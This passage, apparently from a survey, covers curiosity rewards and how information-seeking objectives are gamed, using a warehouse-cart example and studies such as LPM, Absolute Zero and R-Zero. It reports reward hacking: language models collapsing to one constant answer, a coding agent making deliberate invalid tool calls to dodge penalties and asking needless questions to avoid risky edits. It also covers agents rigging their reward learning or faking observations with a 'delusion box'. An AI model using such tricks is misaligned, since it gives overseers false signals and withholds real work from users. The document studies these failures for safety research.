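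Suppose the cart can watch a fair coin toss or make a brake test on a floor that is equally likely to be slippery or not. Its wheels skid in 90% of tests on a slippery floor and in 10% of tests otherwise. Before either experiment, both results are a 50-50 guess, so each has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing whether the floor is slippery would not help to predict the coin, so the coin's second term is also 1 bit and its information gain is zero. For the brake test, knowing the answer would reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the cart makes the test and skids, it becomes 90% sure that the floor is slippery, and further tests are worth less:

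| Experiment | Uncertainty about the result (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, however many came before | 1.00 | 0 |
| First brake test | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Brake test after one skid | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Brake test after two skids | 0.50 | 0.03 |

These figures explain the noisy TV problem. A cart that seeks prediction error, measured in bits, has no preference between the two experiments at first. After one skid, the expected error is 0.68 bits for the next brake test and still 1 bit for the coin, so the cart chooses the coin and stays there. The more it learns about the floor, the less error it expects from another brake test, and the less reason it has to return. A cart that seeks information gain never chooses the coin, and it has little reason to test the floor once it is nearly certain of the answer.

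The gain is hard to compute. The cart needs a probability for every hypothesis, and when the hypotheses are all the possible settings of a neural network, it can only approximate those probabilities. Hou and colleagues describe the usual approximations, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, as computationally demanding and hard to scale to camera images. The list of hypotheses can also be incomplete. If worn brake pads cause the skids but the cart's hypotheses cover only the state of the floor, it will assign 99% probability to a wrong explanation after two skids.

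### Learning progress

Learning progress is the rate at which prediction error falls as a system gathers data on something. A designer can reward it by comparing the error before and after an update, without listing hypotheses or estimating noise. Random static produces no reward on average because the error doesn't fall. Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1991, and Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ten and others in which people appeared to monitor their own progress when choosing what to explore.

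Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), starts from a formal definition of the noisy TV. The next observation, *o*′, is

$$o' = g(s',a)+\varepsilon$$

where *g* is the part that follows from the next state and the action, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the environment works. As ε grows, it dominates the observation, and rewards based on error or novelty increasingly follow the noise. The noise may always be present in some place, like a television that someone left on, or the agent may trigger it by an action, like pressing a button on the remote.

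LPM uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the system records the logarithm of its mean squared error. An error model learns from recent records to predict how large that logarithm would have been, in the same situation, before the dynamics model's latest update. The reward is the difference:

$$r_t^{i}=\underbrace{\hat{e}_{\text{old}}(o_t,a_t)}_{\text{expected log error before the update}}-\underbrace{e_{\text{new}}(o_{t+1})}_{\text{actual log error after it}}$$

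If the cart's old model would have been wrong by 34 centimetres and the new one is wrong by 17, the squared error has fallen to a quarter. The reward is then the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. For static, the two terms are equal on average, so the rewards from individual frames cancel out.

Hou and colleagues prove that, assuming independent Gaussian noise, an idealized version of this reward is at least proportional to the information gain. Under one further condition, the reward is zero only if the model has learned nothing. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem is weaker because it gives only a lower bound. Although a large gain guarantees a large reward, the reward could also be large when the gain is small.

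#### How LPM performed

In the simplest test, one handwritten digit always led to the same image and another led to a random one. LPM's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA), which estimates the noise and subtracts it, needed about 400. EDT, which rewards distance from states the agent has already visited, continued to give higher rewards for the random images.

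Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on a simulated car in a valley, counting how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each method visited. A noisy version added an action that froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Method | What earns the reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | fall in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble | disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
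| EDT | distance in time from states already visited | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | a learned measure of difference between states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | error in copying a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| IDF | error in predicting features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM came fifth of seven without noise and first with it, but its lead over the ensemble was 6 points, across five runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points. IDF's drop from 91% to 13% is much clearer evidence of the harm a noisy TV can do.

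The pattern was similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and ten runs per method. Without noise, EDT reached 1,276 places and LPM about 1,269. LPM reached the most places when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when a random photograph replaced the camera view while the agent stood still (1,340). LPM covered more of the maze with the noisy wall than without it, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

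On clean and noisy versions of three Atari games, LPM had the highest score in four of the six tests. Noise reduced its score in *Space Invaders* by less than 5%, while EME, which scored highest on the clean version, lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where rewards are very rare, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. In a maze with lava, where too much exploration kills the agent, LPM did about as well as the controllable-feature method and clearly better than the others. None of these rewards includes a safety limit, so an agent that explores using any of them learns to avoid lava only through the reward it loses by dying.

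### Progress inside the model

While a model is learning, its prediction error can stay flat for a long time before a sudden improvement, or rise briefly on the way to a better solution. A reward based on falling error would then be zero or negative, even though the model is learning. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, therefore look for progress in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

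Each training example produces a gradient, a direction in which to change every parameter so that the error on that example falls. Momentum is a running average of past gradients. If there is something to learn, many examples push the parameters in a consistent direction and the momentum grows. Noise pushes in a different direction each time, so its effects mostly cancel. The method scores a new example by how strongly its gradient acts on parameters that are already changing:

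$$r^{i}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left|\frac{g_k\,m_k}{s_k}\right|$$

Here *d* is the number of parameters, *g*ₖ is the new example's gradient for parameter *k*, *m*ₖ is the momentum, and *s*ₖ puts parameters of different sizes on a common scale. Because of the absolute value, an example counts whether it supports or opposes the current direction of change.

Blad and colleagues tested the score on an image classifier that chose its training examples from four groups, in which 0% to 75% of the labels were random. They added up the classifier's error over training and compared the total with that under random selection. Choosing by prediction error made the total 23% worse, because the classifier spent its time on the noisiest labels. Choosing by momentum made it 1% better. In a second experiment, the labels were arbitrary but fixed, so the classifier could memorize them. The momentum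 score did not speed up learning on colour photographs. On handwritten digits, the total was 8% below random selection with prediction error and 4% below with momentum.

In a navigation task with a chain of rooms, turning around acted as an unintended noisy TV. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so each turn can reveal things it could not have predicted. In the six-room version, an agent rewarded for prediction error spent most of its steps turning around and did barely better than one with no curiosity reward. Replacing prediction error with the momentum score, with no other changes, let the agent solve the task.

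Nobody has yet compared this method directly with LPM. Blad and colleagues expect that LPM would also help in the rooms, but they didn't test it because it adds a second network with its own training dynamics. Both sets of experiments suggest that learning progress protects against noise but offers little advantage when there is none, and sometimes does worse than a simpler rule. That protection could matter in a warehouse, where people, reflections and flickering lamps create plenty of noise.

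Learning progress still doesn't measure usefulness. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't separate learning that helps with the task from learning that doesn't, such as memorization. A cart could make steady progress at predicting scuff marks on a wall. A system may even find ways to raise its score without learning anything useful, a problem for every rule described so far.

### Value of information

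The brake test gives the same 0.53 bits whether the floor is on the cart's main route or in a storeroom that no route crosses. The storeroom result can't affect anything the cart does, so it is worth nothing. Decision theory captures this with the value of information, which compares the best decision the cart could make after seeing a result with the best it could make without it:

$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\mid y\big]\Big]-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\big]$$

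*U*(*a*) is how good action *a* turns out to be, and *y* is again the result of the test. The value is above zero only if at least one possible result would change the best action.

Suppose only fragile parcels are at stake, since harm to people is counted in the separate safety cost. Braking early loses 10 minutes of delivery time a day. Braking late loses no time on a floor with good grip, but on a slippery floor it loses 60 minutes a day to repacking. If the two floors are equally likely, braking late loses 30 minutes on average, so the cart brakes early. If it makes a brake test and skids, it keeps braking early. If it stops cleanly, the chance of a slippery floor drops to 10%, the expected loss from braking late drops to 6 minutes, and the cart switches to braking late. The two results are equally likely, so its average loss after the test is 8 minutes instead of 10. The test therefore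 saves an average of 2 minutes a day, before subtracting the time lost to the test itself.

If repacking took 200 minutes a day, the same test would be worth nothing. Even after a clean stop, braking late would lead to an expected 20 minutes of repacking a day, so the cart would brake early whatever the test showed. Two clean stops, however, would lower the chance of a slippery floor to about 1%, which is low enough to justify braking late. A pair of tests is therefore worth about 3 minutes a day, but a cart that values only one test at a time would never run the first.

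To use this rule, the cart has to work out its best action for every possible result of every possible test and sequence of tests. It also needs to know which decisions it will face. If the owners open a route through the storeroom next month, the floor there will start to matter. A practical compromise is to rank measurements by information gain or learning progress, but only include those that bear on the cart's job, such as the grip on floors it crosses. Tests that could hurt someone also need a safety limit, however much they would reveal.

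### Language models that set their own tasks

Training a language model involves a similar choice about which problems it should practise on. People normally make that choice, but in *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both propose tasks and solve them.

The proposer writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then sees part of this and has to either predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The correct answers come from running code, so neither a person nor the model has to supply them.

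The solver attempts each task several times. If it always or never succeeds, the proposer's reward is zero, because the task offers little to learn from. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use two copies of a model, one to write mathematics questions and one to answer them, and no computer to check the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The proposer earns 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, presents a variant called Prism that favours somewhat easier questions. Before any bonus or penalty, the proposer's rewards are:

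| Share of attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case for middling difficulty comes from how the solver learns. In R-Zero and Prism, training compares several answers to the same question and makes the solver more likely to give those that score above the group's average and less likely to give those below it. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, all the scores equal the average and the solver learns nothing from the question. The variance of right-or-wrong scores is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. It is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25, is still 0.19 at 75%, and falls to 0.09 at 90%. Mishra argues that questions at 75% give a steadier training signal. Absolute Zero instead gives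 the highest reward for the hardest task that the solver still sometimes gets right.

#### Random answers again

A solve rate of 50% can also mean that the answer is random, which is the noisy TV problem again. Absolute Zero tries to accept only deterministic programs by running each one twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match. A program that outputs the result of a fair coin toss would still pass half the time.

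R-Zero has no such check. It discards questions on which fewer than three of the ten answers agree, partly because low agreement often points to an ambiguous question. But a badly worded question with two plausible readings could still split the answers evenly and earn the proposer the maximum reward. The most common answer can also be wrong. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) warns that a model supervised only by itself can settle on confident mistakes that it can't detect. It instead rewards the proposer for questions on which several different solvers disagree, which applies the ensemble rule to exam questions.

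#### Gains and plateaus

Training on self-chosen tasks can improve small models. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. On tasks similar to those used in training, the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

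R-Zero (Huang et al.) compares solvers trained on questions from a trained proposer with solvers trained on questions from an untrained one, which helps separate the effect of choosing questions well from the effect of practising at all. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 45.0 with the untrained proposer and to 49.9 with the trained one, so the choice of questions accounted for about two thirds of the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with the untrained proposer and to 53.7 with the trained one, so most of the gain did not depend on training the proposer. The paper gives slightly different totals in different places (the abstract puts the smaller model's gain at 6.5 points), but this doesn't change the comparison much.

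The gains didn't last. The smallest R-Zero model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round of training and then got worse, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before declining. Mishra blames a loss of variety, arguing that the proposer settles on a few types of question that reliably earn a high reward. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so it misses problems that are reworded or repeated in a later round. Variety matters in R-Zero, since removing even this penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3.3 points.

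Prism sorts questions into 128 clusters by meaning, records how often the proposer has visited each one, and gives up to six times as much reward for a question in a rarely visited cluster. It scored 4.0 points higher than R-Zero on one mathematics test and 3.7 points higher on another, and beat five rival methods on six of seven tests. But it built the clusters from about 12,500 existing problems, so it still depends on material that people collected.

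The exact difficulty target may matter less than the formulas suggest. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero's proposer the R-Zero reward, which peaks at 50%, and final accuracy fell by 2%. They also found that the trained models did better than the originals with a few attempts at each problem, but with many attempts the originals caught up or moved slightly ahead, though that lead was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find answers it could already produce, but doesn't enable it to solve problems the original couldn't. They tested one method on two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for much larger ones.

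All these methods work best on tasks with checkable answers. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to let a model also practise on tasks without them by training a judge alongside the proposer and solver. The judge relies on a fixed set of examples that show which of two responses is better, so even this loop needs some outside information.

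## How information-seeking objectives are gamed

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system finds an easier way than its designers intended to raise its score for learning, without learning anything useful. The false reward can come from the surroundings, as with a noisy TV, or from the system itself.

### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose that each time the cart's prediction error falls, it earns a reward equal to the drop, and that its error on the sealed floor is now 0.2. If the error rises to 0.6 and then falls back to 0.2, the cart earns 0.4, although its predictions are no better than before. A hundred such cycles earn 40, while learning to predict the floor perfectly would earn 0.2 in total.

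The cycle is hypothetical, but the cart wouldn't have to erase its memory on purpose, because neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new data. Half the warehouse still has rough concrete, and if the cart's model has no input for the type of surface, whatever it learns on one floor makes its predictions worse on the other. A cart that drove back and forth between the two halves could collect 0.4 after every crossing. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives a simpler example of a reward that a robot can earn without exploring. Designers reward the robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping this will make it explore, but it soon discovers that it can earn the reward by turning in circles.

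Designers can remove the profit by charging for rises in error as well. The reward for each update is then the old error minus the new one, and over many updates the terms in the middle cancel:

$$(e_0-e_1)+(e_1-e_2)+\dots+(e_{T-1}-e_T)=e_0-e_T$$

One cycle brings a penalty of 0.4 on the way up and a reward of 0.4 on the way down, so the total is zero. If later rewards count for less, the total is slightly negative because the penalty comes first. With a discount of 10% between the two, it is −0.4 + 0.36 = −0.04.

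However, the system can penalize only the rises in error that it detects. While the cart trains on the sealed floor, its error on rough concrete rises. If it compares errors only on the stops it has just made, it will miss that rise and record only the improvement on the sealed floor. The engineers could keep a fixed set of recorded stops from both floors and test the whole model on it after every update. This would detect rises in error under the conditions in the set, but the set goes out of date whenever the floors, loads or wheels change.

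### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Many methods for training a language model without correct answers take the training signal from the model itself. R-Zero, for example, uses agreement with the model's own most common answer.

Another is self-certainty. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from being equal:

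$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer of *T* tokens, *U* gives every token the same probability, and *D* is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The formula doesn't include the correct answer. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50-50 prediction scores 0, a 90-10 prediction 0.51 and a 99-1 prediction 1.61.

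He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the agreement reward does to a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If training continued until it had got everything it could from one round of votes, the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. A real update goes only part of the way, but in the same direction.

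If the model's most common answer to a question is right, its accuracy on that question rises from 40% to 93%. If the most common answer is wrong, and starts at 40% while the right one starts at 30%, accuracy falls from 30% to under 4%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly reports that the model converges on its most probable answer even when that answer is false.

#### When accuracy stopped following the reward

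In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by rewarding agreement among its 32 answers to each question. When the model was trained on 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as that of a model trained with the correct answers. Accuracy peaked at about twice its original level after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then fell as the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer produces answers that always agree.

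In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition soon reached nearly full agreement, and its accuracy levelled off around step 125. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, at step 846, gave the final answer 0 to unrelated science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model reached the correct figure, 68.4 grams, in its written reasoning but then answered 0. It earned the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

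These step counts come from different models and datasets, so they can't be compared directly. He and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training one 1.7-billion-parameter model with five different confidence and agreement rewards. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

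| What earned the reward | How the model went wrong |
|---|---|
| High probability for the whole answer | It gave very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total |
| Low average uncertainty (two versions) | It repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict |
| Self-certainty, or agreement between answers | It declined slowly, without collapsing in the first pass through the data |

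He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 of them, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. It switched from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. But training on six problems where the highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong led the model to solve two problems it had not trained on. Confidence training can therefore bring out ability that a model already has, even though the training doesn't check any answers.

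#### Remedies for false confidence

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, when performance peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. This keeps the gains, but it relies on external answers and ends the learning, so it offers little to a system that must keep adapting.

Other remedies change the signal. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that directly maximizing self-certainty raised accuracy before the model collapsed, while using self-certainty only to weight answers relative to one another kept training stable. Longer runs by He and colleagues suggest that such choices delay the decline more than they prevent it. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version, and its voting accuracy stayed steady while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Rephrasing should expose answers that depend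 on wording, but a model that answers 0 to every question would still give matching answers.

*Two is better than one* (2026) found that self-certainty alone reduced a model's output to templates of about 100 tokens. The paper combines self-certainty with agreement, which makes the score harder to raise with a trick that works on only one of them. But both measures come from the same model, so a confident mistake that it makes every time scores well on both.

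He and colleagues favour checks outside the model, such as running a program or testing a proposed solution numerically. For the cart, the equivalent would be a tape measure or a ceiling camera. Such a check doesn't get weaker as the model gets more confident, so it addresses the cause of the problem. They call their evidence preliminary, and the approach works only for tasks where checking is easy and reliable.

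### Steering the source of information

An outside source helps less if the system can influence what it learns from that source. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that has to learn its reward function while already trying to maximize it. For example, the cart might ask a supervisor whether speed or gentle handling matters more. If the shift manager always says speed and the safety officer always says gentle handling, the cart can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

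In their notation, a history *h* is the full record of the agent's actions and observations, and a learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function *R* after that history. The agent starts with beliefs ξ about which environment it is in. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy π, and this must also hold from any later point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable, which means that the agent's behaviour can push the expected result of learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

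A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. There must be a fixed rule η that links each possible environment μ to the right reward function, so that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu,\eta)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

The agent's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but they can't affect which reward function is correct in that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

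Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. In their simulation, an agent on a small grid can collect money, worth 10 if banking is the right career, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two, and the first parent the agent asks determines which career its reward treats as right. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct, and compare this agent with a second one whose reward is fixed in advance by what the mother would say.

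| What the agents believe about the parents | What the first agent does | Reward it expects | Its reward by the mother's answer | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
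| They agree, but the answer is unknown | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first two cases are riggable. In the first, the agent spends four extra moves on a question whose answer it already knows, because only the mother's spoken answer makes banking its official goal. In the second, it knows that either parent would say doctor, so it avoids asking and stays officially undecided. The third case is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the agent can't make banking a more likely answer on average, but it can still choose the more convenient parent and learn the wrong thing. The last case is the only one in which the agent's choices reveal the answer without affecting it.

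The second agent uses Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, which bases the reward on what would have happened under some default behaviour. Their example is an agent told to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned it on. The agent can still write its own message, but it can't learn from that message what the people would have written.

This removes the incentive to steer the answer, but someone has to define the default behaviour and what counts as asking, and the agent has to estimate events that never happened. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That is awkward for deployed systems, because engineers usually want to be able to correct a reward after seeing what it produces.

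### A coding agent that avoided bad scores

Cursor's engineers had to make such corrections to Composer, the company's coding agent. According to Jackson and colleagues, each retraining cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, training adjusts all the model's weights, and the engineers release the new version if it passes their tests.

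The five-hour cycle keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

This training improved Composer 1.5 on all three reported measures in A/B tests with live users. The company's measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

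Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. It often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and the training process originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. The engineers removed this incentive by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The fix has little downside, since even an accidental invalid call is a failure.

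The second problem was harder to fix. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions. A simple reward shows how this happens. Suppose an accepted edit scores +1, a rejected one −1 and a question 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for an edit is

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1.$$

An edit with a 30% chance of acceptance is worth −0.4, so the model does better by asking a question, whether or not it needs the answer. Under this rule, it should ask whenever the chance is below 50%, even if the request is clear and the code is just difficult.

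A small penalty for each question barely helps. With a penalty of 0.1, the model still asks whenever the chance is below 45%. A penalty above 0.4 would stop it from asking at 30%, but would also discourage questions it needs to ask.

Designers could instead score the whole task. If an honest question raises the chance of acceptance from 30% to 80%, the edit that follows is worth +0.6, so the model raises its expected score by asking. If the answer changes nothing, the edit is still worth −0.4, and the model could stop without editing and score 0, unless unfinished tasks are also penalized. If that penalty were a full point, the model would attempt an edit with a 5% chance of acceptance, since −0.9 is better than −1, and Cursor also wants to avoid such over-eager edits.

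Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate, but they don't publish the new formula. A stable editing rate shows that the model has stopped asking questions instead of editing, but not that its remaining questions are useful. Checking that would require seeing whether the answers improved the edits.

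Language models can also learn to avoid answering when the reward depends on their stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, at the end of its 500-step training, declined to offer educated guesses on some questions because its confidence reward favored declining. The examples are hand-picked, though the paper describes them as representative.

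Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users, rather than a simulated benchmark, judge the model, and that each attempt works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Live use gave the engineers a chance to notice the tricks, but only if they were monitoring the right numbers.

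### Agents that can fake their own observations

Composer exploited gaps in its scoring rules but did not control the data those rules used. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that does control its data. Their "delusion box" stands for any means by which an agent can alter its observations before they reach it. For example, a cart with access to its wheel sensor's software could report perfect stops to itself.

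An agent that seeks reward has a clear reason to use the box. Let *P* be its estimate of the chance that the box exists, and let *r̄* be the average reward it would earn without using it, where the highest possible reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the agent can set its own reward to 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

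$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that normally earns half the maximum reward needs to be only about 67% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent pursuing a goal would also use the box, to show itself that it had reached the goal, and that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would feed itself observations that are easy to predict. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

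Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a person using drugs, although the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. Dupoux and colleagues make a broader comparison with animals. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but internal signals, such as those behind exploration and play, drive their day-to-day behaviour. When such a signal no longer fits an animal's surroundings, following it can lead to addiction or self-harm. Dupoux and colleagues warn that artificial agents driven by similar signals may have the same weakness.

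This is an analogy, not an experimental result, but it applies directly to their design, whose fixed controller relies on prediction error and uncertainty. Their evolutionary process could weed out agents that pursued those signals for their own sake in simulation, but it might miss a signal that failed only in a real warehouse unlike the simulated ones. Engineers can correct a bad signal much faster than evolution can, provided they notice it and can still change the controller.

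#### Why a knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposes an agent that has no teacher and no outside reward, and tries only to explore its world completely. It starts with a set of programs, each of which could be the true description of its environment, and gives each one a weight. Its utility after a history *h* is

$$u(h)=-\rho(h),$$

where ρ(*h*) is the total weight of the programs still consistent with everything it has observed. The agent therefore gains by ruling programs out.

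Self-made observations do little to rule out programs. If the agent sets the box to show a perfect stop, it sees a perfect stop in every possible world that contains a box, so it can't use the observation to distinguish those worlds. To rule out more programs, it has to look at the real world. The ideal version is also immune to the forgetting cycle, because its score depends on its whole history, which it never loses. Nor would it gain by becoming more confident without new evidence, since that rules out no programs.

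These protections depend on strong assumptions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument requires a box that can't produce truly random observations and a world the agent can't already predict. If the box could toss a fair coin, it would supply 1 bit of surprise at every step. A world the agent predicts correctly 90% of the time supplies only 0.47 bits, so an agent that seeks surprise would choose the box. This is the noisy TV problem again, which both *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describe for agents that seek surprise.

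Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by rewarding expected information gain instead of surprise. They show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, so it would ignore a coin-tossing box.

Even with this repair, Ring and Orseau's argument assumes an agent that already knows its environment. They only expect that an agent still learning would behave similarly. Their agents also don't have to be computable. A real system has to approximate the information gain with a neural network that can forget or make wrong predictions with high confidence, so it may be vulnerable to the tricks that the ideal agent resists.

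A pure knowledge-seeker also wouldn't deliver any parcels. If its designers added a reward for deliveries, the agent would again have a reason to fake them, and whether it did would depend on how heavily they weighted curiosity.

Even the ideal agent, which doesn't fool itself about what it has learned, can be unsafe for others. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, but many harmful actions don't trap the agent. A cart built this way might stay clear of the edge of a loading dock, where a fall would end its learning, but it would have no such reason to avoid driving into a loaded shelf to find out how the shelf falls.

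## Exploring only where safety can be inferred

The cart can use slow stops to learn about slightly faster ones, and safe-set expansion turns this idea into a procedure. The safe set contains the situations or actions that current evidence shows to be safe, up to a stated chance of error. The system tests only inside the set, and each result may justify adding a few more actions from just outside it.

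### How a safe set grows

The procedure goes back to SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) presented in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One application was spinal cord stimulation, where a doctor looks for the electrical pattern that best helps a patient recover but must never apply a painful one.

For the cart, suppose the engineers mark a line across an empty aisle and have the cart start braking 0.65 metres before it. The margin is the distance between the cart and the line when the cart stops, and a speed is safe if the margin is not negative. The engineers already trust the cart at 1.0 metre per second. At that speed the measured margin is 0.48 metres. The measurement may be off by 3 centimetres, so the true margin is at least 0.45 metres.

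To certify other speeds, the cart needs a slope limit *L*, the most by which the margin can change for each extra metre per second. A tested speed *x* certifies another speed *x*′ if

$$\ell(x)-L\,|x-x'|\;\ge\;h$$

where ℓ(*x*) is the lower bound on the margin at *x*, and *h* is the smallest acceptable margin, here zero. If the slope limit is 1, the margin at 1.45 metres per second is at worst 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, so the test certifies every speed up to 1.45.

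SafeOpt then chooses its next test from inside the set. It considers expanders, which are actions where a good result would certify something new, and actions that might still turn out to be the best. Among these, it tests the one whose outcome is least certain. For the cart, that is usually the fastest certified speed, since it lies furthest from past tests. The cart tests 1.45 metres per second, updates its bounds, enlarges the set and repeats:

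| Speed tested (m/s) | Margin measured (m) | Lower bound (m) | Certified up to (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 1.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.71 |
| 1.71 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.83 |
| 1.83 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.88 |
| 1.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.90 |

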